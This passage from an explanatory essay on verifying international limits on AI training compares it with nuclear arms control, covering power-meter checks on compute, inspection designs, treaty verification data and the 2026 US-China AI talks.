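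In tests on Nvidia A100 chips, an owner could hide at least 41 per cent of capacity from a power meter, and in the worst case the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of capacity. The figure can exceed 100 because hidden work can use simpler arithmetic that runs faster. If the rival could also re-run the declared work under the same conditions, the upper bound fell to 5.9 per cent. The 100,000 chips in the example could perform 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 29 days at peak speed. If the same fractions applied to them, the owner could hide about 10²⁶ operations from a power meter alone, which is a whole run at the limit, but only about 1.5 × 10²⁵ with re-running. The calculation also assumes that the declared work took place, which a power meter cannot confirm.

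### How far the nuclear comparison holds

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker argued in 2023 that, with enough preparation, verifying limits on large-scale AI training would be no harder than tasks governments had already managed with nuclear weapons. He compared three difficulties:

- Secrecy: owners would have to disclose where their data centres are, but the superpowers told each other where their missile bases were.
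- Cost: by his rough calculation, inspecting data centres would cost about as much as the IAEA's inspections of nuclear plants, or less.
- Lack of precedent: every strong nuclear system grew out of a weaker one, as START I's inspections grew out of INF's, so governments could begin with a small system for AI.

He conceded that governments cared less about AI security than about nuclear weapons and would probably accept less trouble for it. His argument also relied on security features inside the chips. Two years later, he and his co-authors found that those features faced "severe, unsolved" problems, and they gave more attention to taps and sensors outside the chips. The preparation he asked for is therefore a bigger job than it looked in 2023.

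Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, doubt that nuclear verification methods can be applied to AI without much new research. They work at an American national laboratory and write mainly about military AI. They point out that nuclear inspectors relied on physical measurements that any trained expert could check, such as the neutron readings used to distinguish an SS-20 missile from an SS-25. No instrument can show in advance that an AI system will behave dangerously.

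The usual reply is to limit something measurable instead, such as the amount of compute in a training run or the model's score on an agreed test. SALT limited launchers, and the number of warheads then grew by thousands. Baker and his co-authors admit that a limit on operations or test scores may not capture what governments want to prevent. Better sensors would not answer this objection, because it concerns the choice of what to measure.

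Software is also easy to copy. A destroyed missile was gone, but a company could delete a forbidden model in front of inspectors and keep another copy on a disk. Limits on AI compute partly address this, since a copied model still needs chips to run, and serving millions of users takes a great many. Scher and Thiergart would also keep powerful models inside closely guarded data centres. Neither measure would help much if someone could do serious harm by running a stolen copy on a small group of chips, and Baker and his co-authors largely exclude use on that scale from their scheme.

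Fujimoto and Benz note that governments developed nuclear weapons, whereas private companies are developing AI. But private ownership doesn't rule out inspection. Under the INF Treaty, Soviet officers monitored the gate of a private contractor's plant in Utah, and the IAEA inspects commercial nuclear power stations. A harder problem would be telling whether a company had broken the rules on its own or with its government's help. Baker and his co-authors suggest requiring governments and cloud providers to report violations promptly, so that a failure to report would count against them.

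The speed of change is a harder problem. Nuclear weapons developed over decades, but Fujimoto and Benz warn that AI may advance while diplomats are still negotiating. Baker and his co-authors accept that no fixed limit could last forever. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems while other countries prepare defences against them. Negotiators could also let a consultative commission adjust the thresholds, though the US Senate might object to officials changing a treaty's central limit in private.

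## Choosing who would check AI: the rivals themselves, an agency or a shared network

Governments that agreed to limit AI, for example by banning training runs above a certain number of operations, would have to decide who checks the data centres as well as how. The United States and China could check each other, as the superpowers did. An agency like the IAEA could send inspectors to both. Or an international staff could gather data and leave the member states to judge it, as under the nuclear test ban.

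### One suspicious site, three procedures

Suppose satellite pictures show a large undeclared data centre in China. The table sets out what would probably happen next under each design.

| | Mutual checks | Agency | Shared network |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | The United States raises it in a consultative commission | Inspectors ask to visit the site | Members study the same data and can vote for an inspection |
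| Who decides whether it is a breach | Each government for itself | The agency's governing board | Each member for itself |
| If China refuses to cooperate | The United States publishes the charge, retaliates or withdraws | The board reports China to the UN Security Council | Members respond alone or together |
| Who is left out | All other countries, including those that make chips or host data centres | No member, unless the agency copied the Non-Proliferation Treaty and exempted the leading powers | Countries that do not join |

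The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, have called for the United States to coordinate with China on slowing AI development. Altman said in September 2026 that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). If such a deal broke down, retaliation could be much faster than with missiles, because the largest data centres could finish a forbidden training run within days. That speed makes the threat of retaliation credible, but it also means that a false alarm could end the agreement within a week.

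In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari argue for a new inspectorate rather than giving the job to the IAEA. They would model it on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose roughly 100 inspectors enforce the Chemical Weapons Convention, partly because of how the OPCW works with industry. The new body's inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely, and others when a member asked or the data looked wrong.

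An anomaly in the data would start an inspection automatically, without any government having to accuse another. The three writers want this because governments have not demanded inspections of suspected violators backed by a great power. Automatic inspections would help with a small country under American or Chinese protection, but less with the United States and China themselves, because an agency on the IAEA model would report a breach to the Security Council, where both have a veto.

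Washington could offer many countries AI chips in return for admitting inspectors, as it once offered nuclear technology. It would struggle to make China the same offer, because it refuses to sell China its best chips.

The same plan includes a monitoring network modeled on the test ban's. It would collect data from power grids, chip export records, patterns in cloud computing use, and telemetry that companies volunteered. If the network followed the test ban more strictly, its staff would send the data to every member and start no inspections themselves. A government without satellites could then examine the same evidence as Washington or Beijing.

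The comparison has a serious weakness. An underground explosion shakes seismometers in other countries whether or not the tester cooperates, but grid data and cloud records would come from the country under suspicion, which could withhold or falsify them. Chip exports are the main exception, because the seller has records too. HK01 (2026), a Hong Kong news site, reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington research institute, that American chips will supply about 65 per cent of China's AI compute at the end of 2027. Nearly half of that would be in data centres abroad that rent to Chinese companies. American sales records could therefore cover at most two-thirds of China's compute, and less as China makes more of its own chips.

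### What the treaty data show

In April 2026 about 60 arms control specialists and students spent two days working with a database of treaties at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, in Sweden. Three of the resulting essays are relevant to the choice between these designs.

Andersson Sundén and his co-authors examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. An institution's inspectors carried out 3 of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral treaties (4.9 per cent) and 18 of the 38 in multilateral treaties (47.4 per cent). They attribute the higher multilateral figure to the difficulty of organising hundreds of mutual inspections and the greater weight of a neutral body's findings, and they see a strong precedent for an AI inspectorate. But more than half of the multilateral mechanisms did without an institution's inspectors. Many of the bilateral mechanisms must also come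 from a few treaties between the same two governments, so they can hardly count as independent choices.

They also found that institutional inspectors used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as the parties' own inspectors did. This supports their plan to rely on continuous monitoring and hold inspections in reserve. They are less convincing on national technical means, the sensors that each state operates itself. All ten clauses in their data that protect these sensors from interference are in bilateral treaties, and they think a multilateral AI treaty that left them free to operate would be new. But the Comprehensive Test Ban, which is multilateral, already lets members use their own sensors and forbids interference with them.

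*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on the intensity of their verification. The score combines six factors, with the most weight on the number of mechanisms and the depth of access. START I scored highest at 58.7, followed by New START at 56.8 and INF at 53.7. The paper concludes that multilateral talks produce weaker verification even for equally dangerous weapons. Yet the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which several powers negotiated and the IAEA checked, came fourth at 48.8.

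The scores depend on weights that the team chose, though its online tool lets users change them. Some results are odd. For example, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system, scored 18.8, slightly more than the Antarctic Treaty, which has one. The scores measure a treaty's provisions, not whether they would catch a cheat. For AI, the team expects reporting duties and agreed triggers to be feasible well before deep access to models or training data.

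The third essay, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, covers 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021. Nearly 40 per cent had no oversight at all. Governments concluded 17 agreements with what the essay calls independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. That label is misleading because it includes SALT, INF and START, in which the parties checked each other. The number of new verified treaties did fall, but that is not evidence that governments turned away from neutral inspectorates in particular.

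The essay recommends a coalition of willing states for autonomous weapons, modeled on the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which 111 states signed but the United States, Russia and China did not. Such a coalition might establish a norm against some uses of AI, but it could not limit the largest training runs if the two countries that conduct most of them stayed out.

### The superpowers' objections, one by one

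Espionage is still a concern, mainly for checks that expose models or code rather than for chip counts. An international staff would not remove this risk, because some of its members would come from countries with their own AI projects.

Washington, at least, seems to want control over judging compliance as much as it did in the Cold War. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xinhua (2026), the Chinese state news agency, reported that China's Foreign Ministry wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. These positions roughly reverse those over the Baruch Plan in 1946. But Beijing's support for the UN does not commit it to admitting UN inspectors, and China gives up little by offering that support while Washington opposes the idea. Automatic inspections would be the hardest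 feature for either country to accept, because neither could stop one by withholding its consent.

Having only two parties would help less with AI, because the two governments would also need Taiwan's chip factories to cooperate, and some owners in other countries might have enough chips for a forbidden training run. One possible compromise is to follow the 1963 test ban, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated among themselves and then opened to all countries.

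In 1972 the superpowers could do without inspectors because they trusted their own satellites. Satellites would be enough for an AI treaty only if it capped the number of large sites. The United States is also building up other sources of information about Chinese AI, and China has no comparable sources on American AI. In November 2026 the United States began requiring a licence before data centres abroad could rent American chips to Chinese companies, and a bill before Congress would make exporters of advanced chips confirm where the chips are. Both measures are meant to restrict China, but they could also give Washington evidence about Chinese training runs.

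Openness is still unequal, but the side that gains more from inspections would depend on what is inspected. Much more is already public about American data centres than Chinese ones, so the United States would learn more from inspections of those sites. China would have more to gain from inspections inside the laboratories. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that tests over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones. Each side might therefore accept checks on buildings and chips more readily than checks on code, though for different reasons.

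### Secrets that belong to companies

The superpowers inspected missiles that belonged to governments, but the most valuable AI secrets belong to companies, which also hide them from competitors at home. An inspector at OpenAI could learn things that Google would pay for. This makes staffing harder for an international agency, and also for a government that borrows experts from industry. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies earn $500,000 to $3 million. Paying 100 inspectors $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, far less than a large data centre costs. The greater risk is that inspectors would leave to work for the companies they had inspected.

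In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI, an Indian news agency. Such evaluators could see much more than the American monitors at Votkinsk, who never entered the plant. But a company can withdraw a voluntary offer, and both companies are American, so Washington would learn nothing about China from the arrangement. Beijing would also have little reason to trust evaluators it had no part in choosing. The arrangement may help a treaty mainly by giving people practical experience of how outsiders can examine a model without taking its secrets.

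Inspectors of either kind would also lack proven equipment for checking what the chips compute. The United States and China could try out their tools as the superpowers did in the joint experiment of 1988. Each would measure the other's declared training run of a model with no commercial or military value.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have not come close to that. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, held their first talks on AI during trade negotiations in New York, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry statement carried by Wallstreetcn (2026), a financial news site. Trump and Xi met in Washington soon afterwards. The White House announced regular talks on AI, called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue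 amid AI tensions*). The two countries would also set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents.

The Greek technology site InfoCom (2026) pointed out that the announcement did not settle when the channel would open, which incidents would count or what each side would share. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. He told VOA, in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, that each government would first need to make its own companies report such incidents. Gong Ke, a Chinese AI expert, also called for mandatory reporting and common definitions.

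Such a channel would resemble the missile-launch warnings that Washington and Moscow kept exchanging after New START's inspections ended. It would not verify anything, because neither country could tell whether the other had reported every incident.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA found no mention of this agreement in any written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor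 it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. It would be one of the hardest limits on AI to verify, because no sensor could show from outside whether an officer had really considered a strike or merely approved what a machine recommended.

Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured some minimum limits on AI but had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*). In September, however, both governments had rejected calls for a slowdown, and a Chinese spokesman dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering". Bessent has asked for more transparency between the two countries, and China says it is willing to keep talking, but neither position is a proposal for verification.

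It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. The Taiwanese United Daily News (2026) reported on 21 November that the two sides had confirmed it for the 27th. In early December Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, citing the South China Morning Post, described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear. Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.
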